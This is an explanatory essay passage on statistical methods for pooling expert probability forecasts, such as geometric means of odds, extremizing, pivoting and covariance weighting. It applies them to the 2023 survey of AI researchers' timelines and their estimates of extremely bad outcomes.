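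*Geometric Pooling*, by Pettigrew and Weisberg, gives an example of how much evidence a geometric rule can lose. Two people start out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 tosses, but pooling their probabilities for each possible bias geometrically gives the same result as 50 heads in 100. The pooled result is centered on the right value but reflects only half the evidence. By the same algebra, pooling a thousand people with separate evidence leaves only one person's worth. The mean does worse here, because it gives a distribution with peaks near 30% and 70% when the combined tosses point to 50%.

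Dietrich and List conclude that the geometric rule suits experts who share their information, and that multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them suits experts with private information. Most real groups fall in between. For these, *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that the mean is underconfident, and that any fixed weights trade off what the forecasters know separately against what they know in common.

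The geometric mean of odds thus fits the earlier model of private and shared error if the errors are measured in log odds. It suits experts who misread the same evidence in different ways, but it does not remove the error they share. If everyone's log odds are too low by 1, the pooled log odds are also too low by 1, and an event that should get a probability of 10% on today's evidence gets about 4%. The median would be too low by the same amount, and the mean would also be too low.

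AI researchers share much of their evidence, which favours averaging over multiplying. But some of them probably disagree because they hold different models of how AI will develop, and perhaps at most one of those models is right, which favours the mean.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 survey

In the 2023 ESPAI, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of probability rising over time to each person's three points, then took the mean of the curves for each year. Adamczewski's December 2024 reanalysis of the timing answers tests how much such choices matter.

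He couldn't apply the geometric mean of odds because, for almost every year, many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 100%, and many respondents had given exactly those answers. The odds of a 0% answer are zero, so one such answer makes the product zero regardless of the other answers. One answer of 100% makes the product infinite, and if both occur, the result is undefined. Computer rounding also affects the result, because software can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1.

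Among the five invented respondents from the first section, E gave both good outcomes 0%, and B gave "extremely bad" 0%. Pooling geometrically over the five outcomes therefore gives those outcomes 0%, even though the other three respondents considered outcomes at both extremes possible. This leaves "neutral" with 40% and "on balance bad" with 60%.

One person's zero should make the pooled probability zero when it reflects conclusive evidence. In another example from Pettigrew and Weisberg, one person sees that the first of two coin tosses is heads, and another sees that the second is tails. The geometric rule correctly leaves only heads followed by tails. The mean also gives a third of the probability to two heads and a third to two tails, although each of those outcomes contradicts what one person saw. But nobody has seen whether AI will automate all work by 2040, so a 0% answer is a strong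 opinion or a rounded number.

One remedy is to cap extreme answers, or winsorize them. With a cap at 1%, anything below 1% becomes 1% and anything above 99% becomes 99%. But the choice of cap can determine the result. If two experts say 0% and 10%, the geometric mean of odds is 3.2% with a cap at 1%, 1.0% with a cap at 0.1%, and 0.3% with a cap at 0.01%. Adamczewski therefore considers capping unsuitable for a headline figure, but he uses it to examine the published method. For both tasks and occupations, the mean gives roughly the same curve as the geometric mean of odds with every answer capped at about 10% and 90%. He considers such a cap extreme because half of the respondents were asked specifically for the years in which the probability would reach 10% and 90%.

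Some of these answers may be unreliable, though. When respondents gave the probability that AI could automate all tasks or occupations by 2103, the middle half of their answers ran from 25% to 100%, so at least a quarter were practically certain. In the comments on *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025), a reader doubts that such people are experts. Vasco Grilo replies that people may write 0% when they mean a very small probability, but would hardly write 100% when they mean 90%, so he assumes that those who answered 100% are overconfident.

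Averaging years instead of probabilities fails for a different reason, which is that an answer in years has no upper limit. Among respondents who gave the number of years until a 50% chance of full automation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. Adamczewski therefore had two options left, the mean and the median of the probabilities.

In every case shown, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it. In the early years, most respondents give the milestone almost no chance, but a minority who give it a high chance pull up the mean. In later years, most are nearly certain it will have happened, but a sceptical minority pulls the mean down. The median stays close to the majority view in both periods, so its curve rises more steeply and suggests more certainty.

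The median can be unstable when opinion is split. Adamczewski found that answers about full automation by 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Suppose 51 of 100 people say 5% and 49 say 95%. The median is 5% and the mean is 49%. If two people switch from 5% to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the mean rises only to 51%.

His preferred estimate uses the median and combines the answers about tasks and occupations, weighting each question equally. The table compares this estimate with curves based on the published method.

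| Forecast from 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI), mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2110 in the second row is from Adamczewski's comparison, and Grace and colleagues give 2116. The HLMI result alone suggests that researchers saw a 20% chance of complete automation by 2031, but the combined estimate reaches 20% 17 years later. The combined estimate also takes only 55 years to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for tasks and 792 for occupations. It looks more certain than either of the curves it replaces, even though combining two questions with such different answers adds disagreement. The likely reason is that it uses the median. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that using the median is an improvement, and says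 he chose it because it gives the same result for probabilities as for years.

Adamczewski is moderately confident about combining the two questions. Of the first 20 articles he checked that cite the survey, seven reported a date for one or both milestones. Six of these mentioned only the earlier date, for tasks, and none mentioned only the later one. A single estimate makes it harder to report only the earlier date. The objection is that the combined date, 2073, doesn't answer either question as the respondents understood it, and depends on the decision to weight them equally. Adamczewski replies that the published curves already combine two question formats that produce very different dates.

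These dates all reflect opinions from autumn 2023 and shouldn't be read as current forecasts. Grace and colleagues report that the date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2060 only a year earlier.

### Reporting more than one number

A survey can also report the range of answers instead of a single figure. Adamczewski recommends showing the middle half of responses, which runs from 1% to 60% for automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048. The middle 95% would cover almost the whole chart. The range overstates how much researchers disagree, because some of it is due to wording, and the same people might have answered differently in another format. Someone interested only in what will happen might still want to see the range, because sensitivity to wording is a reason to distrust any one answer.

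If the answers form clusters, reporting the size and typical answer of each is more informative than reporting one average that few people hold. For example, "about half say 5% and half say 95%" is a better description than "49%", and it helps readers who have reason to trust one group more. The clusters could come from two question formats rather than two schools of thought, so it makes sense to look for them within each format first.

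Imprecise pooling treats a set of probabilities as the group's opinion. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the pooled opinion can be the whole interval from 1% to 10%, which contains every possible weighted mean of the two. It can also be just the two original answers. The group updates every probability in the set on new evidence, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 turns the interval into 8.3% to 50%. The result is the same whether the experts pool before or after they update. Elkin and Pettigrew show that the interval has this property and never goes beyond the range of the experts' answers, a combination that no reasonable rule for producing a single probability can achieve. Keeping only the original answers also ensures that if all the experts consider two events unrelated, the events remain unrelated for every probability in the set.

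This approach works when the correlation is unknown because it doesn't rely on the experts' errors cancelling. It also shows which conclusions depend on which expert you believe. Suppose a precaution costs 4 and would prevent a loss of 200. It is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 2%. If the experts' estimates range from 3% to 10%, the precaution is worthwhile whichever expert is right, and nobody needs to choose a pooling rule.

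When the answers are 0.1% and 10%, the choice of pooling rule determines whether to take the precaution. It is worth taking at the mean of 5.05%, but not at the geometric mean of odds, 1.0%. Imprecise pooling, which keeps a set of probabilities, doesn't settle the question, because the expected loss without the precaution could be anywhere from 0.2 to 20. Critics can reasonably object that people who have to act need either a single figure or a separate rule for making decisions with a set.

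Elkin and Pettigrew describe two such rules. Maximality rejects an option only if some other option is better for every probability in the set. Here it rejects neither option, so it doesn't settle the choice. Gamma-maximin compares the worst expected result of each option, which is a loss of 4 with the precaution and 20 without it, so it favours the precaution. But the most pessimistic expert determines the worst case. In a survey of thousands, someone will almost always give a very high probability of disaster, and someone else will give zero. Elkin and Pettigrew acknowledge this problem. One extreme expert can widen the set until it runs from 1% to 99%, and these methods have no established way to give that expert less weight.

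Leaving out the most extreme answers makes the set usable again, but deciding how many to leave out is as subjective as choosing where to cap them. The set can also be too narrow because it doesn't account for errors that all the experts share.

A decision maker who needs a single figure can choose one from a published distribution, using a rule that suits the decision, and then check whether another reasonable rule would lead to a different choice. A published average alone doesn't allow this. The decision about the precaution depends only on whether the probability is above 2%, which is often easier to settle than whether it is 3% or 5%.

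## Methods that correct for shared information

The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds do not adjust for how much evidence the experts share. Methods that do adjust for it need more information than the experts' answers. Some need the experts' past errors or the probability the experts started from, and others need extra survey questions.

### Weighting by the covariance of errors

Suppose two unbiased experts estimate the same quantity. Their errors have standard deviations of σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ. In 1969, J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out which weighted average of two such estimates has the smallest error variance. The first expert's weight is

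w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the second expert gets the rest, 1 − w₁.

Let the first expert's errors have a standard deviation of 2 and the second's a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are unrelated, the first expert, who is less accurate, gets a weight of 0.2. If ρ is 0.5, the weight is zero. If ρ is 0.8, it is negative:

w₁ = (1 − 1.6) / (4 + 1 − 3.2) = −1/3

The more accurate expert then gets a weight of 4/3. If that expert says 10 and the less accurate one says 13, the combined estimate is 4/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 13 = 9, which is lower than either expert's estimate.

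The negative weight makes sense because the less accurate expert tends to err in the same direction as the more accurate one, but by more. For every point by which the more accurate expert is too high, the less accurate one is on average 1.6 points too high. If the less accurate expert gives the higher answer, both are probably too high, and the more accurate one is too high by a third of the gap between them on average. The gap here is 3 points, so the best estimate is 10 − 1 = 9. This combination has an error variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for the more accurate expert alone and 2.05 for the simple mean of the two.

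The improvement depends on knowing ρ quite precisely. Suppose someone knows both standard deviations exactly but estimates the correlation from ten resolved questions. If the true value is 0.8, the estimate will fall between about 0.34 and 0.95 in 95% of cases, which puts the less accurate expert's weight between +0.09 and −0.75. At either end of that range, the combined estimate has an error variance of about 1.1, so it would be better to ignore the less accurate expert. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, find that negative weights emerge when highly correlated forecasts have similar variances, and that estimates of the weights are then very imprecise. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero, which is safer but gives up some of the theoretical gain.

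For more than two experts, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, give the general formula

w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**′Σ⁻¹**1**)

where Σ is the table of every expert's error variance and every pair's covariance, and **1** is a column of ones. Robert Winkler arrived at the same weights in 1981 by treating the experts' estimates as evidence with normally distributed errors and applying Bayes' rule.

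In practice, simple averages often beat these weights, a finding known as the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues report that an equally weighted combination came third for yearly data in M4, a large forecasting competition. One explanation, which *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits to Smith and Wallis, is that estimating the weights adds error. If the best weights are nearly equal, this error outweighs the benefit of estimating them. Estimated weights can even be further from the best ones than equal weights are, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes the empirical performance of Bates and Granger's weights as poor.

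Surveys of AI researchers provide far too little data to calculate the best weights. Weighting the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI would require about 3.9 million error variances and covariances, and most of that survey's forecasts concern dates still in the future, so their errors can't be measured yet. If all respondents are assumed to be equally accurate and equally correlated, the best weights are equal and the result is the simple mean. Weighting also can't remove an error that everyone makes by the same amount, because the weights add up to 1.

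### Combining log odds

When experts give probabilities, the best combined answer can be more extreme than any of theirs, because each may hold a different piece of evidence. Kahn's model covers every degree of overlap between independent and identical evidence. Let L₀ be the log odds of the probability the experts started from, and Lᵢ the log odds of expert i's answer. The pooled log odds L* are then

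L* = L₀ + [(L₁ − L₀) + … + (Lₙ − L₀)] / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

The formula requires equally well-informed experts who are calibrated, meaning that events they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time. It also assumes that their log odds are normally distributed, with the same correlation ρ between every pair. Kahn measures ρ among questions with the same outcome, so experts don't count as correlated merely because they all recognise the truth.

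If five experts each start at 50% and move to 70%, each has log odds of 0.85, and the total is 4.24. If ρ is 0, the divisor is 1 and the pooled probability is 98.6%. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 3 and the pooled probability is 80%. If ρ is 1, the divisor is 5 and the pooled probability is 70%, the same as each expert gave. The table also shows results for five experts who all say 10%.

| Each of the five says | Starting probability | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
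|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 98.6% | 80% | 70% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.002% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 2% | 99% | 26% | 10% |

The same formula extremizes the pooled estimate, making it more confident, and limits that confidence when experts are correlated. It multiplies the experts' average shift in log odds by n / (1 + (n−1)ρ), which is the effective number of experts. The result lies between a plain average of log odds, which treats the group as a single expert and is underconfident unless their evidence is identical, and the sum of all the shifts, which treats the experts as independent and is overconfident if they share any evidence. With ρ at 0.5, the multiplier can't exceed 2, so even thousands of experts who all say 70% justify a pooled estimate of no more than 84%.

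Correlation therefore limits how far to extremize, but in this model it never justifies being less confident than the average expert. Lower confidence can be justified if the experts are overconfident. For example, if their log odds are typically twice as large as their evidence warrants, the five who say 70% justify only 67% when ρ is 0.5. This could easily happen in a field with a shared misconception, which would lead everyone to overstate how much they know.

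Kahn simulated groups of up to ten experts to test how wrong assumptions about their correlation affect accuracy. Treating the experts as independent worked as well as the full model when they were independent, but accuracy fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts increased. Simply averaging their probabilities was clearly worse than the full model at low correlations and about as good at a correlation of 0.5. Averaging is therefore safer than assuming independence when the experts are likely to be strongly correlated.

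The starting probability matters as much as the correlation. With ρ at 0.5, the same five answers of 10% justify either 2.5% or 26%, depending on the starting probability. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, study the case where the person combining the forecasts doesn't know this probability. They show that, for a large group of experts with independent evidence of the same kind, no rule can guarantee appreciably better accuracy than always saying 50% across all possible starting probabilities and kinds of evidence. This is a worst-case result, and many rules do well in ordinary cases.

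ESPAI provides neither input. Respondents to its question about long-run impact don't report what they would have thought before considering the evidence, and there is no record of earlier machine intelligences from which to calculate a base rate. If the respondents' average were 9%, someone combining their answers could reasonably start from 1% and extremize the average upward, while someone else could reasonably start from 20% and extremize it downward.

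### Estimating how far to extremize

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, model the overlap between forecasters' evidence directly. They represent everything relevant to an event as a pool of tiny pieces of evidence, some for it and some against. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees a fraction δ of the pool and shares a proportion λ of that with any other forecaster. The pooled forecast is easiest to calculate with probits. The probit of a probability p is the number z for which Φ(z) = p, so 50% has a probit of zero, as it does in log odds. For n forecasters, the model multiplies the average probit by

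α = γ √(1−δ) / √(1−γδ), where γ = n / (1 + (n−1)λ)

The term γ has the same form as the effective number of experts, with overlap in place of error correlation. If five forecasters each see 20% of the evidence, share half of it with one another and all forecast 70%, the pooled probability is 83%. It would be 70% if they shared all of their evidence and 100% if they shared none, because together they would then have all the evidence.

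Satopää and colleagues estimate δ and λ from the forecasts for a single event, on the grounds that well-informed forecasters should give probabilities further from 50% and forecasters with mostly the same evidence should give similar probabilities. On 44 superforecasters' predictions of 123 world events, the average squared error was 0.132 for the mean probability, 0.128 for the average of log odds and 0.123 for the overlap model. The overlap model's error was about 7% lower than the mean's, without using any information about the forecasters' past accuracy.

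Both clues would be misleading in a survey of AI researchers. The model treats disagreement as a sign that people have seen different evidence, and therefore as a reason to extremize. Yet ESPAI respondents who saw different question formats gave very different dates for HLMI, even though neither group had extra evidence. The model would also count someone who answers 0% or 100% as exceptionally well informed. Finally, it assumes that forecasters are calibrated and that the event has a prior probability of 50%, and neither assumption is safe for human extinction.

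Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, avoid estimating the overlap. They ask which rule does best if an adversary chooses what each expert knows in order to make the rule perform badly. Their rule takes the mean of k experts' estimates and moves it away from the prior, the value everyone would have expected without special evidence:

estimate = prior + d × (mean − prior)

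The factor d is 1.29 for two experts, about 1.41 for three and about 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, in large groups. In the paper's introductory example, US growth has averaged 3% a year and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The mean forecast is 1.33%, and applying d lowers the estimate to 0.64%.

A factor of 1.73 is a compromise, because the right factor would be 1 if all the experts saw the same evidence and could be as large as k if each held a separate part of it. To prove their guarantee, Neyman and Roughgarden assume that each expert correctly uses the evidence they have, that the prior is known and that further evidence has diminishing returns. The last condition rules out cases where clues are worthless separately but give the answer together. For example, if two people each see one random digit, 0 or 1, and are asked whether the digits match, both will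 say 50% and no pooling rule can recover the answer.

The guarantee also weakens as the group grows. Neyman and Roughgarden measure how much a rule improves on the prior, as a share of the improvement possible with all the experts' evidence. With two experts, their rule is guaranteed at least 76% of that improvement, and the mean at least 71%. With five, the figures are 41% and 34%. For a large group of k experts, they fall to about 2.6/k and 1.9/k. With 2,778 respondents, both guarantees are therefore below 0.1%, although the factor may still work well in a survey of that size.

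The choice of prior and method can greatly change the result for AI risk. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome in the 2023 ESPAI was 9%. Multiplying this mean's distance from the prior by 1.73 gives 15% with a prior of 1%, 1% with a prior of 20%, and −21% with a prior of 50%. The rule can produce impossible probabilities like the last one because it is meant for quantities such as growth.

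Extremizing has a good record where averages tend to be on the right side of 50%. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, compared 21 pooling methods on predictions of whether published findings would replicate, and some of those methods on two sets of geopolitical forecasts. An extremized mean did best on most measures in all three data sets, although the differences were small. Hanea and colleagues chose how strongly to extremize by optimising it on the same data, which makes the method look better than it would on new data. They point out that the plain mean was on the right side of 50% more than 84% of the time, and that extremizing does badly when the group is often wrong. Their version for the replication data turns 70% into 94%. It would turn ESPAI's 9% into about one in 20,000, and nobody has shown that such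 a large adjustment is justified for AI researchers' answers.

### Asking respondents about one another

Some methods estimate the effect of shared evidence by also asking each person to predict the others' average answer. Palley and Soll introduced one such method, pivoting, in 2019. It needs no past results, and it works because people who have information that others lack usually expect the others to answer differently.

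Suppose everyone on a large panel has read a report that puts the cost of a project at $10 million. Half of them also have their own evidence, which differs from person to person but on average points to the true cost of $20 million. They give their own evidence a weight of 80% and the report 20%, so their estimates average $18 million. The other half estimate $10 million. The panel's mean is $14 million, which is too low because the report influenced every estimate.

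When the organisers ask for predictions of the panel's average, the members who have only read the report say $10 million again. The better-informed members realise that half of the panel will say $10 million, and they expect the other half to have evidence somewhat closer to the report than their own. Their predictions average $13.2 million. The mean prediction is $11.6 million, which is $2.4 million below the panel's actual mean. This gap shows which way the private evidence points.

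Write f̄ for the mean estimate and ḡ for the mean prediction of others' estimates. The original "minimal" pivot adds the gap once:

f̄ + (f̄ − ḡ) = 2f̄ − ḡ

Adding the gap f̄ − ḡ to the mean once gives $16.4 million in the example. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) proposes adding it twice, 3f̄ − 2ḡ, which gives $18.8 million. The ideal correction divides the gap by pw, where p is the proportion of people with private evidence and w is the weight they give it. Here pw is 0.4, so the ideal estimate is 14 + 2.4/0.4, or $20 million. But an organiser rarely knows p or w, and underestimating them makes the correction too large. Rilling proves that in a very large group that fits this model, adding the gap twice never increases the expected squared error compared with the mean, whatever p and w are. Adding any larger fixed multiple could increase it.

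Rilling tested both pivots on twelve existing experiments, each with 46 to 165 participants. The neutral pivot had a smaller typical error than the mean in all twelve, and the difference was statistically significant by a lenient standard (p below 0.1) in ten. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Error reduction, minimal pivot | Error reduction, neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 5% | 9% |
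| Prices of pictured groceries | 7% | 13% |
| Biased coins, some people with private evidence | 16% | 27% |
| College basketball, round of 64 | 1% | 1% |
| Trivia, first of five difficulty levels | 14% | 25% |
| Trivia, last of five difficulty levels | 4% | 8% |

The gains were large in the coin experiment, where the organisers had given some people extra information, but tiny in basketball. With groups of about five, the neutral pivot performed poorly because both averages were too noisy.

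The "surprisingly popular" method, which Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed in 2017, applies similar reasoning to votes. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if it loses the vote. Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% wrongly say yes, but on average the group predicts that 85% will. "No" gets 35% of the vote compared with a predicted 15%, so the method selects it. Most people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that Philadelphia is the obvious guess, so they expect to be outvoted.

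Peker's "surprising overshoot", a related method for numerical estimates and probabilities, uses the proportion of people whose prediction of the others' average was too high. Rilling compared seven methods across twelve experiments. The surprising overshoot had a smaller error than the mean in eleven experiments and was the most accurate of the seven methods in four. The neutral pivot was the most accurate in the other eight.

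Both approaches would be easy to add to a survey of AI researchers. LEAP has included a question about other panellists' answers, but ESPAI respondents give only their own percentages for long-run impact. If ESPAI respondents, whose mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9%, had expected their colleagues to average 6%, the minimal pivot would give 12% and the neutral pivot 15%.

But such a result would be hard to interpret, because pivoting attributes the whole gap to private evidence, and researchers could instead be wrong about their colleagues. If many of them worry about AI in private but rarely mention it, they may all underestimate how common the worry is, and the pivot would exaggerate the risk. An answer can be surprisingly popular for the same reason. If 1% of a group believe something absurd and the others assume that hardly anyone does, the absurd answer gets more votes than predicted.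 Organisers can check how often this happens with trivia questions, but not with questions about humanity's long-run future.

If every researcher makes the same mistake and expects colleagues to agree, f̄ and ḡ are equal and the correction is zero.

### Asking for reasons

If experts explain their answers, an analyst can count each piece of shared evidence once. Suppose three people start at 50% and have all read study A, which justifies adding 1 to the log odds. Each has also read one study that the others haven't, which justifies adding another 0.5, so they all say 82%. Averaging their answers gives 82%, which gives the three separate studies the combined weight of one. Adding up their log odds gives 99%, which counts study A three times. An analyst who knows what each of them read can add 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 to get 92%.

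In *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025), experts report one after another and see all the earlier reports. An expert who sees only probabilities can't tell how much of a colleague's evidence is new, but reasons let each expert separate new evidence from evidence that earlier reports already covered. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a group can learn faster and reach a more accurate final answer when its members share their reasons.

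Srinivasan and colleagues also address the effort of writing explanations. In their scheme, a supervisor combines the experts' reports, and the organiser pays each expert according to how much their report improves the supervisor's forecast. An expert could earn the same payment with less work by giving only a probability, so the supervisor has to commit to ignoring reports without reasons. The payments normally depend on knowing what happened, but Srinivasan and colleagues also discuss a variant for questions without an available answer.

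This theoretical result depends on splitting explanations into distinct pieces of evidence. Real arguments overlap in less obvious ways. Two researchers might cite different papers that rely on the same data set, or describe the same idea in different words.

Hanea and colleagues tested a cruder use of reasons, giving more weight to participants who offered more of them. This method's results were mediocre, and its average squared error was among the worst of the 21 methods. The researchers suspect that participants discussed their reasons in person and didn't write them all down. The method also counts reasons without identifying which are the same, so its results provide little evidence about whether removing duplicates would help.

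ESPAI's percentages on long-run impact come without explanations. But some of the AI Digest's respondents explained their forecasts, and a reader could have used their comments to question the common assumption about revenue growth before the results came in. This works only for assumptions that people write down, so it misses those they consider too obvious to mention.

### Weighting by past performance

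Performance weighting gives more influence to experts who did well on questions with known answers, such as Cooke's calibration questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi analysed 49 studies and found that the typical error was about 12% smaller with performance weights than with equal weights when both methods combined the experts' whole distributions.

Hanea and colleagues note that the evidence for performance weights comes from studies like these, in which experts estimate quantities. They add that measuring skill reliably takes many more questions when experts give probabilities of events. For example, suppose each of a series of unrelated events has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. After ten questions, the second forecaster has the lower average squared error 35% of the time. The first forecaster's expected advantage doesn't reach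 twice its standard error until after more than 300 questions.

For this reason, Hanea and colleagues looked for other signs of skill. They gave participants an optional quiz on statistics and research methods before asking whether published findings would replicate. Quiz scores correlated weakly with accuracy, though the correlation was statistically significant. The researchers also tried weighting estimates by how narrow people's uncertainty ranges were, how much they changed their minds after discussion, and how well they said they understood the claim. Many of these methods did slightly better than the simple mean, and weights that used the ranges were among the more promising. But the researchers doubt that the differences justify asking participants for much more information.

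Organisers could give performance weights to the AI Digest's respondents and LEAP's panellists, who have predicted benchmark scores that are now known. ESPAI has fewer resolved questions. A larger problem is that skill at predicting benchmark scores may have little to do with judging whether advanced AI would be good for humanity. Weighting might also make little difference. The AI Digest respondents who expected HLMI soon were about as accurate about 2025 as the others, so weighting by accuracy would leave the balance between the two groups roughly as it was.

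Reweighting helps only if some experts avoid the mistake that others make. All the methods in this section rely on differences between experts' answers, their past errors, their reasons or their expectations of one another. An error that every respondent shares and nobody suspects creates no such difference, so none of these methods can detect it. Resolved questions can expose a shared error in past forecasts, and an organiser could then adjust everyone's new forecasts by the average past error. That may be reasonable for forecasts of AI benchmarks over the next year, but past errors about the speed of progress don't show how to adjust estimates of extinction risk.

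## How well the headline findings on AI's long-run impact hold up

Most claims about what AI researchers expect in the long run go back to the 2023 ESPAI. AI Impacts gives these results for the five-outcome question, which 2,704 people answered:

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| Neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
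| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

### The 68% who lean towards good outcomes

Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. This holds up well as a description of opinion. The sampling error on the 68% is about 0.9 percentage points, and averaging the answers leads to the same conclusion, with a mean probability of 52% for the two good outcomes and 27% for the two bad ones.

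Non-response is a bigger worry, because 85% of the people contacted didn't take part. Optimists made up 68% of those who replied, but they would be only half of everyone contacted if they made up 47% of those who didn't reply. That is possible, but Grace's team looked for differences between the two groups and found none likely to change the results much. The other 32% of respondents aren't all pessimists, because they include anyone who gave good and bad outcomes equal probabilities.

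The 68% majority is much weaker evidence that AI will do more good than harm. In the shared-error model used earlier for majorities, a majority of this size makes a positive outcome about 82% likely if the error correlation ρ is 0.2, 66% likely if it is 0.5, and 57% likely if it is 0.8. Even if a positive outcome is likely, the expected value can be negative. If we use the mean probabilities and ignore the three moderate outcomes, it is negative when an extremely bad outcome is more than about 2.6 times as bad as an extremely good one is good.

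### Optimists who don't rule out disaster

Among the optimists, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Across the whole sample, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

Dividing researchers into optimists and worriers misdescribes them, because the groups overlap. Of all respondents, 58% gave disaster at least a 5% chance, and about 33% were optimists who did so. Optimists therefore made up about 57% of the people who saw that much danger.

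Correlated errors don't undermine this finding as a report of opinion, because it concerns how individual people combine two beliefs. But it does depend on the 5% threshold. About 20% of all respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5% but below 10%, and many of them probably wrote exactly 5%. With a threshold of 6%, the share of worried optimists could be much smaller.

The overlap suggests that in 2023 the field had no widely accepted argument that disaster was impossible or that it was inevitable. If it had, most researchers would presumably have heard the argument and answered accordingly. But there could still have been a sound argument that few researchers knew about, or that the whole field had missed.

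### The median of 5%

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It stayed the same partly because so many people choose round numbers. In 2023, answers from 5% up to just under 10% covered about the 42nd to the 62nd percentile. If most of these people answered 5%, the field could have become noticeably more or less worried without changing the median.

In 2022, 48% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%. If another 2% or so had done the same, the median would have been 10% instead of 5%, and people might now say that researchers halved their estimate of the risk in 2023.

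AI Impacts uses the same cluster of answers to defend the 2023 medians against a different criticism. In the worst case it considers, the 5% of people who dropped out were the least worried, and so were the 5% of the remainder who skipped a later question on extinction. The true medians would then be the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, which are still 5%.

Nonrespondents could have a larger effect. The median for everyone contacted would be below 5% if fewer than about 49% of nonrespondents would have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. Among respondents, 58% did, so a gap of about nine points between the two groups would be enough. The 5% median is therefore less secure than the 68% share of optimists, which would still be a majority if the gap were twice as large.

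The share of respondents who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more varied somewhat with experience. It was 48% among those who had worked in their current area for at least 20 years and 56% among those with over 10,000 citations. Grace and colleagues reasonably conclude that seniority had little effect, since no group of senior researchers considered the danger negligible.

The wording of the outcome is a more serious limit on what the 5% describes, because the survey gives extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and sees some signs that the fraction is low. Some respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments. The median researcher gives a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, but may give a lower chance to extinction itself.

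### How precise is the mean of 9%?

The standard error of the mean depends on how widely the answers vary. Answers between 0 and 100% with a mean of 9% can have a standard deviation of at most about 29 points, so with 2,704 answers the standard error can't exceed 0.55 points. It is probably about 0.25 points, because a set of answers that matches the published shares, including the roughly one in ten respondents who gave 25% or more, has a standard deviation of about 13 points.

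The next table keeps the spread of answers at 13 points and adds a shared error. The values of the correlation, ρ, are illustrative because nobody has measured it for this question. The ranges are based on normally distributed errors and are cut off at zero.

| Assumed ρ | Effective number of experts | Typical error of the mean as a forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,704 | 0.25 points | 8.5% to 9.5% |
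| 0.05 | 20 | 3 points | 3% to 15% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 6.5 points | 0% to 22% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 13 points | 0% to 34% |

The first row describes the uncertainty about researchers' average opinion. The other rows describe how far that opinion might be from the probability that today's evidence best supports.

Shared error is as likely to be an exaggeration as an underestimate, unless there is separate evidence about its direction. The ranges look lopsided because a probability can't be negative, not because correlation makes AI more dangerous. The symmetry is easier to see in odds. The best-supported probability is about 3% if researchers' shared error has multiplied the true odds by three, and about 23% if it has divided them by three.

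Because the experts aren't independent, their survey is less informative and should leave people closer to whatever they had good reason to believe beforehand. Dismissing the 9% and treating the risk as zero would also be wrong. Suppose one person starts at 1% and another at 30%, and each moves halfway to the survey's 9% in log odds. The first ends at 3% and the second at 17%. If they trusted the survey completely, both would end at 9%. Taking correlation into account therefore lowers the first person's final estimate and raises the second's.

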